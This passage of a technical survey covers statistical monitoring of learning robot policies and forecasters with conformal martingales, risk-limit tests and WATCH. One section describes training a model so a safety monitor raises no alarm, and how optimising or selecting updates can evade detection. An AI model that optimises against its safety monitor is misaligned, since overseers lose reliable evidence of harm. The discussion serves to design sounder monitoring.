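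| | Rise to 10%: yes/no | Rise to 10%: distance | Rise to 20%: yes/no | Rise to 20%: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes until alarm, old distribution known | 223 | 70 | 33 | 14 |
| Extra violations | 11 | 3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Old episodes needed, growing reference set | 276 | 70 | 50 | 15 |
| Reference episodes needed, fixed set with band | 2,950 | 180 | 330 | 40 |

Distances help because every episode now provides evidence. Clearing a pedestrian by 2 cm or by 20 cm is safe, but 2 cm clearances are more common after the update.

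The gain from using distances depends on what the update does. If it makes violations twice as common but leaves the relative frequencies of distances on each side of the limit unchanged, distances add no evidence beyond the yes/no record. This might happen if the update makes the robot fail to see some pedestrians but otherwise drive as before.

Robot experiments show a similar gain from graded scores. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) compared two policies on tasks such as clearing a counter, using a betting test on the difference between their scores. With partial credit for completed subtasks, the test used 598 simulated trials, compared with 1,280 for the most efficient test on yes/no results. On real robots, it used 286 trials instead of 376 and separated the policies on four of five tasks instead of two. The scores measured task progress, not safety,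 but partial credit helped for the same reason: two failed runs can differ a great deal.

Even a graded score for the whole episode leaves out what happened within it. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, test the rewards from individual time steps, weighting them by how much they vary and how strongly they are correlated. They prove that, over long stretches of data, this weighted sum detects a uniform fall in rewards at least as well as the plain average does. The test can also raise an alarm before an episode ends. It needs a record of normal episodes to estimate the correlations, and about 300 gave reasonable results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

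Sometimes nobody can define the safety cost as a number, so only yes/no labels exist. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches the robot and stops any run that looks unsafe. The method measures the distance between a new state and the states in which the person stopped earlier runs, and warns when the distance is too small. The guaranteed limit on missed warnings applies to one fixed policy, but the distance could still serve as a graded score for monitoring later updates, as long as the operator fixes the set of unsafe states beforehand.

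### An update that makes the robot safer

If the update lowers the violation rate from 5% to 2%, a two-sided gambler who puts half the money on a rise to 10% and half on a fall to 2% will still tend to detect the change. The half bet on the fall must grow 200-fold to raise the alarm, which takes about 436 episodes if the old rate is known. The alarm is correct, since the distribution has changed, but an operator who responds by rolling back the update makes the robot more dangerous.

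A gambler who bets only on a rise doesn't have this problem. At a rate of 2%, the multipliers 2 and 0.947 average 0.97, so wealth tends to fall and the probability of ever reaching 100 stays below 1%. Betting on one side also detects a real rise sooner, because hedging against a fall would add 34 episodes to the 223.

However, the one-sided gambler loses about 4% of its wealth per episode while the robot is safer. After 436 episodes, its typical wealth is about 4 × 10^−8. If a later update raised the violation rate to 10%, an ordinary martingale would need over 800 more episodes to recover, so one-sided bets also need restarts.

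A one-sided bet can still raise an alarm when the robot is no more dangerous than it was at the start. Suppose its violation rate is 5% for 1,000 episodes and then 2% for the next 1,000. The growing reference set then has a violation rate of 3.5%. If another update returns the robot's rate to 5%, violations are more common than in the reference set, so a bet on high costs can gain money even though the original safety bound would be valid again.

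### Testing for change or for harm

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal martingales on two slow drifts in a classifier's data. One drift raised the share of examples from one of two classes from 10% to 45%, and the other raised it from 50% to 85%. Only the second substantially increased the classifier's error. The martingales behaved similarly in both cases and often missed the drift. They consistently detected only a sharper drift, from 10% to 90%. The experiment used one simple betting method without restarts, so better bets might have detected more of the drifts, but they would not have distinguished the harmful one from the harmless one.

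Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test instead whether risk exceeds a limit ε. After each episode, they multiply wealth by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is the episode's cost, between 0 and 1, and λ is the stake, between 0 and 1/ε. If the expected cost of every episode, given everything that happened before it, is at most ε, the multiplier averages at most 1. Ville's inequality then limits the false-alarm probability, as it does for a conformal martingale.

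For the delivery robot with ε = 5%, a stake of 1.05 multiplies wealth by 2 after a violation and by 0.947 after a safe episode. The best conformal bet has the same multipliers, so the delay in detecting a rise in the violation rate to 10% is again 223 episodes. This test has no reference set, so contamination and the cap on evidence don't apply. The stake may also depend on the raw costs, which a conformal test does not allow.

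Timans and colleagues' test also suits a learning policy better. Harmless updates and dependence between episodes can break exchangeability, but the test's assumption still holds as long as the risk of each episode stays at or below ε.

However, the operator has to choose ε, and allowing some tolerance makes detection much slower. With a limit of 7.5%, a rise to 10% takes about 1,120 episodes to detect and causes 56 extra violations. A rise to 20% takes 58 episodes. A rise to 7%, which is within the limit, has at most a 1% chance of ever raising the alarm. A conformal test may still be useful when nobody can say what rate is acceptable, or when the old bound is valuable enough that any change matters.

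This test can also take longer to detect a change that happens late. Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that grows in proportion to the number of episodes before the change. In their experiments, they set the stake to zero whenever the average past cost is below the limit, which avoids most losses during quiet periods. They also base the stake only on recent data, but warn that short windows can increase false alarms.

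They tried the test on an outlier detector that received more and more unfamiliar images, and on predictions of land use from satellite photographs taken over several years. Raising an alarm as soon as the average past loss exceeded the limit was fast but caused many false alarms. On the satellite images, their test had the shortest delays of the methods that guarantee a limit on false alarms. The underlying models did not learn during these experiments, and the paper leaves safe updating to future work.

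### The evidence on policies that keep learning

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no published study that applies a conformal test martingale, or a test of a risk limit, to the safety costs of a policy updated during deployment. The delays for the delivery robot therefore come only from calculation.

The closest study is *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tests updates to robots and driving systems that repeatedly retrain on their own experience. After each round, the researchers run the old and new policies under the same conditions, which they keep hidden from the training process, and bet on the difference in scores. The new policy replaces the old one only if the test confirms an improvement. On driving updates whose true effect was known, the test accepted 11 of 12 improvements and none of 59 deteriorations. Because both policies face the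 same conditions, a change in the environment can't be mistaken for an effect of the update, as it can when a monitor compares new episodes with old ones. However, the method requires extra test runs, and passing under the hidden conditions doesn't guarantee safety after deployment. The scores also measure task performance, not safety during deployed episodes.

Their results also suggest a risk for monitoring deployed robots. In one round, a success classifier updated along with the policy classified 65 of 196 failed attempts as successes. If the system that labels safety violations learns from the same episodes as the policy, the recorded violation rate can stay flat while the true rate rises, and no test based on the recorded violations will detect the increase. The labels should come from a source that the policy's training cannot influence, such as a fixed distance sensor.

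*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) does monitor a model that changes during deployment, an image classifier adapting to unlabelled data. The test compares the classifier's average error since deployment with its error on the original data. Because correct labels aren't available, the test estimates errors from the classifier's uncertainty, and its guarantee requires this uncertainty to remain informative as the classifier adapts. An average since deployment also reacts slowly to late changes. If the delivery robot's violation rate rose from 5% to 10% after 1,000 episodes, the average would take another 1,000 episodes to reach 7.5%, even with no sampling noise.

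Other recent methods keep the policy fixed while they monitor it. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), the monitor learns after every episode, but the robot's policy stays frozen. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a sequential test that runs within a single episode, and any policy update happens between episodes. Such a test can stop a dangerous run early, but it can't detect a rise in the violation rate from 5% to 10%, because that requires accumulating evidence across episodes.

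## A forecaster that keeps learning: false alarms and hidden changes

The martingales described so far monitored models and policies that stayed fixed. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested one on a forecaster that continually updates itself. The forecaster's prediction errors both drove its updates and served as the alarm's scores. The alarm went off in every run on undisturbed data. It also failed when the researchers added a lasting change, because the forecaster adapted so quickly that its errors soon looked normal again.

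### The forecaster and its alarm

The system starts from one of three pretrained forecasting models: TiRex, Amazon's Chronos-2 or Google's TimesFM 2.5. The model stays frozen. At every time step it reads the last 96 values of a series and predicts the next 96. A small adapter then corrects the 96 predictions, using a separate slope and intercept for each. For example, if forecasts twelve steps ahead tend to be half a degree too low, the adapter learns to add half a degree to them.

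The adapter is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks the uncertainty in its settings and changes them more when the uncertainty is higher. It also learns how noisy the data are and how quickly to discount old data.

Han and colleagues used five public data streams: two records of oil temperature in electrical transformers, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. The test periods were 12,922 to 52,117 steps long, with steps of ten minutes, fifteen minutes or an hour.

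Each forecast's score is the sum of its 96 squared errors, each divided by the variance the adapter predicts. If those variances are right, the score averages 96. The alarm ranks each new score among the last 250, splits its wealth across 19 bets on high scores, and goes off when its wealth reaches 20. Every alarm resets wealth to 1 and makes the adapter learn faster for the next 50 steps.

Because this alarm uses a sliding window and resets, Ville's inequality wouldn't bound its false-alarm probability even if the scores were exchangeable. Han and colleagues therefore also ran the saved scores through the textbook test, which uses a growing reference set and no resets. At a threshold of 20, that test has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% on exchangeable scores.

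Most experiments used two kinds of feedback. Immediate feedback gives the adapter all 96 true values as soon as it makes a forecast, which is impossible in real use. Delayed feedback provides them 96 steps later.

### Alarms in every run

Han and colleagues tested three versions of the system with immediate feedback, each in 45 runs that covered every combination of three models, five streams and three random seeds. The alarm went off in all 135 runs, between 18 and 1,340 times per run, and the median first alarm came at step 460. Delaying the feedback didn't help.

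The textbook test crossed its threshold in all 180 replays, whereas exchangeable scores would be expected to produce at most 9 crossings. The replays aren't independent, because they all come from the same five streams. But the result hardly depends on the threshold. In the 90 replays where the adapter learned the noise level, the test crossed a threshold of 1 million every time and 100 million in 80 of them.

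Whether these alarms were false depends on what the operator takes them to mean. The researchers had added no corruption to the streams, but real weather and traffic change, so the scores may well not have been exchangeable. But an operator can't use an alarm that goes off in every run to tell whether something has recently gone wrong with the forecaster.

Other alarm rules didn't solve the problem. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts raised alarms in all 405 saved runs when applied to their p-values, at thresholds from 1,000 to 100,000. WATCH, the weighted martingale of Prinster and colleagues, also crossed the alarm threshold in all 180 replays. One fixed bet on extremely high scores crossed in only 5 of 90 replays, but its wealth shrank on over nine tenths of the possible p-values. By 60% of the way through each run, its log-wealth was more than 10,000 below the threshold, so it could hardly have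 detected a real change.

### Overlapping targets

The targets of two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values, so one unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. An error of four standard deviations, for example, adds 16 to each of these scores instead of the usual 1, which raises them by about 1.1 standard deviations of the score.

The gambler then wins the same bet repeatedly. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one uniform p-value repeats ten times. With the multiplier 2p, wealth after ten bets is (2p)^10, which averages 1,024/11, or about 93. The average would be 1 if the ten p-values were independent.

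Han and colleagues prove that overlapping scores can't be exchangeable, even if the forecaster is perfect and the noise never changes. Let x_t be the squared error at time t divided by its true variance, and suppose these values are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance. The score s_i is the sum of the 96 values from x_i to x_(i+95).

1. The scores s_1 and s_2 share 95 of their 96 terms, so their correlation is 95/96.
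2. The scores s_1 and s_97 share no terms, so they are independent and their correlation is 0.
3. If the scores were exchangeable, every pair would have the same joint distribution and hence the same correlation. Steps 1 and 2 rule this out.

(Their full proof also covers errors without a finite variance.)

To measure the effect, the researchers ran two simulations that differed only in how they generated noise. One drew 96 fresh noise values for every forecast. The other took all targets from a single noise path, so the targets overlapped as they do in real forecasting. The researchers also repeated the comparison with a learning adapter that started from the correct noise level. The table shows how many of 60 runs crossed the threshold, with ranges over three sets of random tie-breaks. The last two columns compare short sequences of about 208 scores, either spaced 96 steps apart or consecutive.

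| Scores from | Targets | Runs crossing, of 60 | Spaced sequences crossing | Consecutive sequences crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | Fresh | 2–3 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Perfect forecaster | Overlapping | 58–59 | 0.9% | 73.5% |
| Learning adapter | Fresh | 1–2 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Learning adapter | Overlapping | 54–55 | 0.3% | 71.9% |

Keeping only every 96th score repairs the test for the perfect forecaster. The scores s_1, s_97, s_193 and so on have no terms in common, so they are independent and Ville's inequality applies again. For the learning adapter, spacing worked just as well in the simulation but is unproven, because the adapter's settings still depend on all the earlier data.

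On the real streams, spacing cut the share of short sequences crossing the threshold from 63% to 3.2% with immediate feedback and from 67% to 4.4% with delayed feedback. The weather stream remained a problem, at 13% and 19%. The original alarm, run live on every 96th score, went off in 11 and 10 of 45 runs instead of all 45. Much of that improvement came from testing less often. Alarms per thousand scores fell only from 3.5 to 2.0 with immediate feedback and from 4.0 to 3.3 with delayed feedback. Spacing also slows detection, since an hourly stream yields only one score every four days.

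### A noise estimate that is still converging

Another simulation had fresh noise for every forecast and no change in the noise or in the relationship the adapter was learning. The alarm still went off in all 60 runs, 33 to 42 times each, and always within 67 steps of the start of monitoring.

The cause was the adapter's estimate of the noise level. After the 500-step warm-up, the estimate was still about three times the true variance, so the scores were far too small. As the estimate fell towards the true variance, the scores rose, and each new one ranked above most of its predecessors. The martingale responds to rising scores in the same way whether the noise estimate is improving or the forecast errors are growing.

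Han and colleagues isolated this cause by switching off one part of the system at a time. All eleven versions that kept learning the noise level after the standard warm-up crossed the threshold in all 60 runs. The eight that held it fixed crossed in 1 to 3 of 60 runs. The fixed estimate was badly wrong, and the average score was about 30 instead of 96, but a constant error doesn't affect a test that uses only ranks. A warm-up of 2,000 steps also worked, with no alarms in 60 runs.

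On the real streams, the alarm still went off in all 45 runs with either kind of feedback when the noise level was held fixed, so something other than changes in the noise level was breaking exchangeability.

### Errors that cluster without any learning

Forecast errors on real data are correlated over time. A model that underestimates traffic at 8 o'clock will probably underestimate it at 9. Han and colleagues removed the adapter and scored the frozen models' own errors to find out how much of the problem existed before any learning. They compared these scores with those from several versions of the adapter, using the textbook test throughout. If the scores were exchangeable, at most 2 or 3 of 45 runs should cross the test's threshold.

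| Scores | Runs crossing, of 45 |
|---|---|
| Adapter, immediate / delayed feedback | 45 / 45 |
| Adapter, one-step-ahead errors only | 27 / 27 |
| Adapter, forecast errors shuffled over the whole run | 5 / 8 |
| Frozen model, errors divided by a fixed variance | 45 |
| Frozen model, errors divided by their recent average variance | 39 |

One-step-ahead errors have no overlapping targets, yet they crossed in 27 runs, so overlap isn't the only cause. Shuffling the errors removed most of the crossings, which suggests that their order matters more than their size. The frozen models' errors also crossed in at least 39 of 45 runs, so the alarms didn't require learning. The exception was the weather stream, where the frozen models with the recent average variance crossed in only 3 of 9 runs, compared with 9 of 9 for the adapter, so the adapter added dependence of its own there.

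A better adapter would not have prevented the alarms. ORCA, a published method that learns to predict a frozen model's errors, reduced the error on all four streams other than weather, even with delayed feedback. Its scores still crossed the threshold in all 45 runs.

An operator can check for such dependence before relying on an alarm. *DOMIC* (2026), which concerns a different kind of change detection, compares the serial correlations in the data with those in randomly reordered copies. If the original correlations are clearly larger, the method calibrates its test on blocks of consecutive observations, which preserve the dependence. But block methods need a lot of data. Han and colleagues calibrated a classical CUSUM on 6,000 scores in blocks of 96, and it raised false alarms in 34% of simulated runs even when the scores were independent. Another calibration that allowed for dependence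 worked well in simulations but still raised alarms in 144 of 180 real runs.

### A lasting change disappears from the learner's errors

To see whether the monitor could detect a real change, Han and colleagues shifted all target values by about one standard deviation from 60% of the way through each test period to its end. The textbook test on every score could not reveal the shift because it had already crossed its threshold beforehand in all 180 replays. They therefore used every 96th score and a restarting alarm rule with a threshold of 400, designed to guarantee a minimum average run length.

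Within 960 steps of the shift, this rule raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen model's errors, but in none of 45 when it monitored the learning forecaster's errors.

The learner had adapted before the monitor could accumulate evidence. On the streams other than weather, the learner's average score in the first 96 steps after the shift was 1.6 to 5.5 times its pre-shift average. In the next 96 steps, it was 0.2 to 1.2 times that average. A monitor that samples the score once every 96 steps therefore records at most one high score. The frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their pre-shift average for at least 2,000 steps.

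Even with the frozen model's errors, detection was slow and uneven across streams. All nine runs on each transformer stream and on the traffic stream raised an alarm within 480 steps, but none did so on electricity or weather. The median delay was 405 steps, or 17 days on an hourly stream. The same rule averaged 0.76 alarms per run on the undisturbed streams. Its guarantee on the average run length doesn't hold for dependent scores.

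The lack of alarms for the learner is partly a good sign, since the learner is meant to adapt to change. With delayed feedback, its errors after the shift were 17% to 70% as large as the frozen model's on the four streams other than weather. On the weather stream they were 2 to 36 times as large, and the monitor raised no alarm there either. The learner had been about as bad on the undisturbed weather stream. A rank test compares a learner's performance with its own past performance, so it can't detect a learner that has performed badly all along.

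### When the response to an alarm causes the failure

Dozens of alarms matter more if each one changes the system. In Han and colleagues' design, every alarm multiplies the adapter's uncertainty about its settings by four, temporarily raises its expectation that they will change, and changes how fast it discounts old data. The researchers call the increase in uncertainty a soft reset because the adapter keeps its settings but treats them as less certain.

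If the uncertainty about a setting is a quarter of the noise variance, a Kalman filter moves that setting 20% of the way towards the value the next observation suggests, but after a soft reset it moves it 50% of the way. The larger move helps if the world has changed, but if the observation is an outlier, it makes the resulting error two and a half times as large.

The weather stream contains a brief disturbance around step 18,537. With immediate feedback, the adapter without an alarm got through it on all three base models. When the alarm and its response were added, the adapter's errors on TiRex and Chronos-2 grew so large that the researchers' safety limit stopped the run for every random seed. Across undisturbed and artificially corrupted streams, 60 of 450 runs ended this way. There were also 60 failures when the soft reset was the only response, but only one when the reset was removed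 and everything else was kept.

These explosions mostly came from one event and from unrealistic feedback. With delayed feedback, only 2 of 450 runs failed, and the reset can no longer be identified as the cause from the data. But the response still did harm in the runs that did not fail. The table gives the mean squared error on the undisturbed weather stream with delayed feedback, averaged over 20 seeds for the adapter.

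| Base model | No adapter | Adapter, no alarm | Adapter with alarm and full response | Same, without soft reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.16 | 5.75 | 8.74 | 2.33 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1.63 | 0.32 |

The full response increased the error on all three models. Without the soft reset, the response reduced the error on two of them. Switching the adapter off would have been best, because the frozen model did better than every version of the adapter in the table and, with delayed feedback, also beat the adapter without an alarm on the other four streams.

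Han and colleagues then connected the better monitor, which tracks the frozen model's errors, to two gentler responses lasting 480 steps. One stopped the adapter from learning, and the other also switched to the frozen model's forecasts. They tested both on a temporary corruption of the target values and on the lasting shift.

With delayed feedback, switching to the frozen model reduced the error to 70% of the adapter's under temporary corruption, but doubled it after the lasting shift. With immediate feedback, switching reduced the error to 67% of the adapter's under corruption, but raised it to 6.7 times the adapter's after the shift. Stopping the learning without switching models increased the error in all four cases, by 3% to 42%. The right response depends on whether the data are faulty or the world has changed, and the alarm does not distinguish between the two.

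### What carries over to a learning policy

Any lesson for policies is an inference, because a policy's safety costs aren't forecast errors. The overlap problem carries over most directly. Suppose the operator scores a robot after every episode by its violations in the last 20 episodes. Neighbouring scores then share 19 episodes, and a single crash raises 20 scores in a row. Ranking each episode's own cost avoids the overlap, although the costs may still cluster.

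The problem with the converging noise estimate can also arise in reinforcement learning, where a policy often learns together with a value estimate, which predicts future costs from the current situation. The operator could use this prediction as a score because it is available before any harm occurs. But if the value estimate starts too low and gradually becomes accurate, the scores rise even though the robot behaves as before. The operator could avoid this by training the value estimate on episodes outside the reference set and freezing it before monitoring begins.

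Schirmer and colleagues address a similar problem in their monitor for adapting image classifiers. The monitor uses uncertainty in place of missing labels, and the scale of that uncertainty changes as the classifier adapts. After each update, they therefore use labelled data from before deployment to reset the uncertainty threshold above which a prediction counts as a probable error. When correct labels are available, their false-alarm guarantee requires only bounded losses and an independent data stream, so the model may change. Overlapping targets would still violate the independence condition.

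A score that measures surprise instead of harm can miss a dangerous change. Suppose a policy's average cost rises from 1 to 2, with the same spread around the average. A value estimate that keeps learning will soon predict 2, and its errors will be as small as before. An alarm based on those errors then stops receiving evidence of the change, even though episodes are on average twice as harmful. An alarm based on the costs themselves would keep receiving evidence, at least until the new episodes dominate the reference set.

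If the policy adapts to a change in its surroundings and its true costs return to normal, the alarm on costs will stop too, which is harmless for a bound on those costs. A frozen copy of the old policy could still reveal that the surroundings have changed. In forecasting, this comparison takes almost no extra work, because the weather is the same whichever model predicts it. But a robot policy affects the data it collects, so the operator can't know what the old policy's costs would have been in an episode that the new policy controlled. The operator must run the old policy in separate episodes or in a simulator.

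That makes the comparison slow. If the old policy drives every tenth episode, and a change in traffic raises its violation rate from 5% to 10%, the comparison needs about 2,230 episodes in total rather than the 223 calculated earlier. The old policy's episodes may also be more dangerous if the new policy has already adapted to the traffic. The new policy can also affect those episodes indirectly, because pedestrians who have become used to a bolder robot may behave differently around the old one. A change in the old policy's violation rate therefore doesn't prove that the surroundings changed independently of the new policy.

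Rolling back to an old policy after an alarm is like switching to the frozen forecaster. It helps if the latest update was bad, but can do harm if the world has changed and only the new policy has adapted. The forecasting results are a reason to test the response to an alarm separately from the alarm itself, including when the alarm is false.

### Training a model to keep the martingale quiet

Han and colleagues' forecaster hid the change as a side effect of reducing its errors. Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, trains a model to hide changes on purpose. The aim is to make the model more robust. If a model's internal features look the same before and after the lighting changes, for example, its decisions probably don't depend on the lighting. The method works as follows:

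1. A neural network converts each training example into features, with the examples kept in the order in which people collected them.
2. Each example's score is the distance from its features to those of the most similar other example.
3. A conformal test martingale bets on the ranks of these scores.
4. Training minimises the model's prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the average wealth.

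Ranks change in jumps, which prevents ordinary gradient-based training, so Majumdar replaces them with smooth approximations. Training can then use gradients to adjust the network's features so that the gambler earns less.

In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to place a red block in a bowl from 300 demonstrations, with the table and bowl colours changing slightly every 100 demonstrations. Wealth rose sharply soon after the first colour change on the features of an ordinarily trained network, but stayed low on the new method's features. When Majumdar tested both policies with much larger colour changes, the ordinary policy failed far more often than in training, while the new one remained reliable.

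A second experiment used images of handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first half of training and 60% in the second. In the test images, the colour agreed only 10% of the time. A model trained the ordinary way relied on colour and failed. A model trained with the new method used the digit's shape, and did about as well as one trained with an existing method that has to be told when the change occurred.

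The benefit was less reliable on a simpler artificial problem. A classifier that ignored the misleading feature could reach 75% accuracy there, while Majumdar's method averaged between 51% and 72%, depending on its settings.

A model whose features raise no alarm may still have learned nothing robust. Majumdar gives an example in which the bowls are always mostly blue and the tables mostly green, with small variations in shade. A network could recognise a bowl as "more blue, less green", and its features would look unchanged throughout training. If the next room has a green bowl on a blue table, the robot will mistake the table for the bowl. Majumdar also warns that the features may hide the change only from the detector used in training, so that another detector would still find it.

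For safety monitoring, the absence of an alarm is therefore weaker evidence that nothing has changed if the learner has been able to optimise against the martingale. Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed changes, so a learner can keep the martingale's wealth low without violating any guarantee. Majumdar's experiments show that the gradient needed to do this is easy to compute when the score comes from the learner's own features, but they concern training data and don't test whether a deployed policy would evade a safety monitor.

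An operator who tries many updates and deploys those that raise no alarm is also selecting for updates that the monitor misses, even without using a gradient. If a harmful update has a one-in-five chance of getting through a trial period undetected, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 89%.

A score based on measured harm is harder to manipulate than one based on internal features, if the learner can't influence the measurement. The choice of episodes to score also matters. Majumdar points out that a detector that uses only training losses can fail when the model overfits, since a model that has memorised every example always has zero loss. Similarly, a policy that trains repeatedly on the same simulated streets could do little harm there and a lot elsewhere. The monitor therefore needs to measure harm in episodes that the policy hasn't practised on. The policy's training objective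 should also exclude the gambler's wealth.

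## WATCH: discounting changes that are already expected

An operator who updates a policy usually wants its behaviour to change, so an alarm from an ordinary conformal test martingale may only confirm that the update took effect. It would be more useful to know whether costs differ from those expected from the known change. For example, if a delivery robot starts making most of its trips at night, its costs will probably rise, but they may still be normal for night trips.

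Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to make this distinction for prediction models. It bets on weighted conformal p-values, in which an old observation counts for more if the new conditions make it more likely.

### Weighting four episodes

Suppose the robot used to make 75% of its trips by day and 25% at night, and the operator swaps these shares. A night trip is now three times as likely as before, and a day trip a third as likely. These ratios are the weights. The table shows three old episodes and one new one.

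| Episode | Time | Cost | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Day | 1 | 1/3 | 5% |
| Old | Day | 2 | 1/3 | 5% |
| Old | Night | 6 | 3 | 45% |
| New | Night | 5 | 3 | 45% |

The weighted p-value takes three steps:

1. Divide each weight by the total, 6.67, to get the shares in the last column.
2. Add up the shares of the episodes that cost less than the new one: 5% + 5% = 10%.
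3. Add a random fraction θ of the new episode's own share, to break the tie with itself.

This gives p = 0.10 + 0.45θ, which averages 0.33. The unweighted p-value is (2 + θ)/4, which averages 0.63. A cost of 5 is fairly high compared with all the old trips, but not compared with the old night trip.

If only the schedule has changed, the weighted p-value is uniform because each episode's share in the table is the probability that it is the new one, given the four episodes but not which of them is new. The likelihood that a particular episode is new is its probability under the new schedule times the probabilities of the other three under the old one. Dividing this by the product of all four old probabilities leaves that episode's weight. If the episodes were exchangeable, each would have a 25% probability of being the new one.

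Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced these weights in 2019 to repair conformal bounds. To get a 95% bound on the next cost, an operator sorts the old costs and adds up their shares until they reach 95%. The next episode's share is assigned to an infinite cost, because its actual cost is still unknown. If that share is above 5%, as it is here, there is no finite bound.

### What WATCH tests

In Prinster and colleagues' setting, a model predicts an outcome, such as sepsis, from inputs such as a patient's age and vital signs. Their null hypothesis replaces exchangeability with two conditions: the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged, and the distribution of inputs has changed exactly as the weights specify. An alarm is evidence that at least one of these conditions is false.

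Since the weights are usually unknown, WATCH estimates them during monitoring:

1. At first, all weights are equal, and the main martingale is an ordinary one.
2. A second martingale bets on the inputs alone. Its score is the distance from each input to its nearest neighbour.
3. When the second martingale's wealth reaches a threshold, WATCH freezes the reference set and trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. An input that the classifier considers 80% likely to be new has odds of 4 to 1, and its weight is proportional to those odds.
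4. The classifier keeps learning from each new input, and the main martingale bets on the weighted p-values.

If the main martingale raises an alarm and the second one has found no change in the inputs, Prinster and colleagues conclude that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both have detected a change, they conclude that the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. The second conclusion can be wrong. If a hospital starts to see older patients just as a new infection appears, WATCH would attribute the alarm to the patients' age even if the infection caused it.

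### Fewer unnecessary alarms, similar delays

Prinster and colleagues first tested harmless changes. In data from a US survey of medical spending, they made young and well-educated people more common after the first 500 observations. The model's 90% prediction intervals remained valid, and the unweighted ones covered more than 90% of outcomes. The ordinary martingale, averaged over 200 runs, still crossed its alarm threshold, but WATCH's did not. WATCH's intervals also became narrower while keeping their 90% coverage.

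Prinster and colleagues then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets. They compared WATCH with tests from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which react when too many outcomes fall outside the prediction intervals. They set the first three methods in the table to a false-alarm probability of 1%. The comparison test in the last column had an average run length of 20,000, and they ran the Shiryaev–Roberts version of WATCH against it. Delays are measured in observations and averaged over 200 runs.

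| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Risk test | WATCH, Shiryaev–Roberts | Risk test for changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected the change about as quickly as the ordinary martingale, as expected, because its weights stay equal until the inputs appear to change. The risk test took more than three times as long, probably in part because it records only whether an outcome fell outside the interval, while the martingales rank the size of the error. Prinster and colleagues call the Shiryaev–Roberts version significantly faster than the risk test for changepoints, but the two were equally fast on the bike data.

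The researchers compared WATCH with the ordinary martingale on images under mild corruption, which they treated as harmless. WATCH reduced the average number of unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 on handwritten digits and from 34.3 to 12.2 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Under the most severe corruption of the photographs, it reduced the average detection delay from 170 images to 130. However, it missed slightly more changes on the digits and on the mildly corrupted photographs. The setup also favoured WATCH, because the researchers mixed some corrupted images into its reference data to improve the weights. Neither method raised a false alarm when the photographs stayed clean, but that result comes from only five runs.

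Whether WATCH treats a change as harmless depends partly on the classifier that estimates the weights. In one simulation, WATCH raised an alarm when it used logistic regression, which couldn't separate the old inputs from the new ones. With a neural network, it adapted to the same change without an alarm.

### Where the false-alarm guarantee has gaps

Ville's inequality applies only if the weighted p-values are independent as well as uniform. Prinster and colleagues originally stated that exact weights make them independent for any distribution. The fifth version of their paper corrects this by adding the condition that an observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order.

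The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. The third is always 1 if the first two were 0 then 1, always 0 if they were 1 then 0, and otherwise another fair flip. Each weighted p-value is uniform on its own, but a gambler who uses the second p-value to decide when to bet on the third gains 8.3% per bet on average.

A policy that takes a training step after every episode can violate the new condition, because the resulting policy depends on the order of the episodes. Retraining from scratch on all past episodes in random order would satisfy it. But if the policy changes after every episode, the exact weights require a sum over possible orderings, which soon becomes too large to compute.

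Freezing the reference set causes another gap because it makes the p-values dependent, as in the unweighted tests of Kuang and Xia. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee then requires either a fresh reference set for every observation or one that matches the true score distribution exactly. A WATCH alarm can therefore also mean that the reference set is too small.

Weights also can't remove dependence over time, and WATCH did no better than the unweighted test on the learning forecaster.

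### From changed inputs to changed actions

When the policy changes, the operator can often calculate the weights instead of estimating them. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied at every step by the policy's probability of the chosen action and the environment's probability of what happens next. Dividing the probability under the new policy by the probability under the old one cancels everything except the policies:

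weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the action taken) / (old policy's probability of that action)

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) used weights for a change of policy to predict the outcome of a single decision. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extended the method to episodes with many steps. The new episode's actions aren't known when the prediction is made, so both methods weight by the probability of the outcome, which requires averaging over the possible actions. A test calculates its p-value after the episode, when the actions are known, so it can use the product directly.

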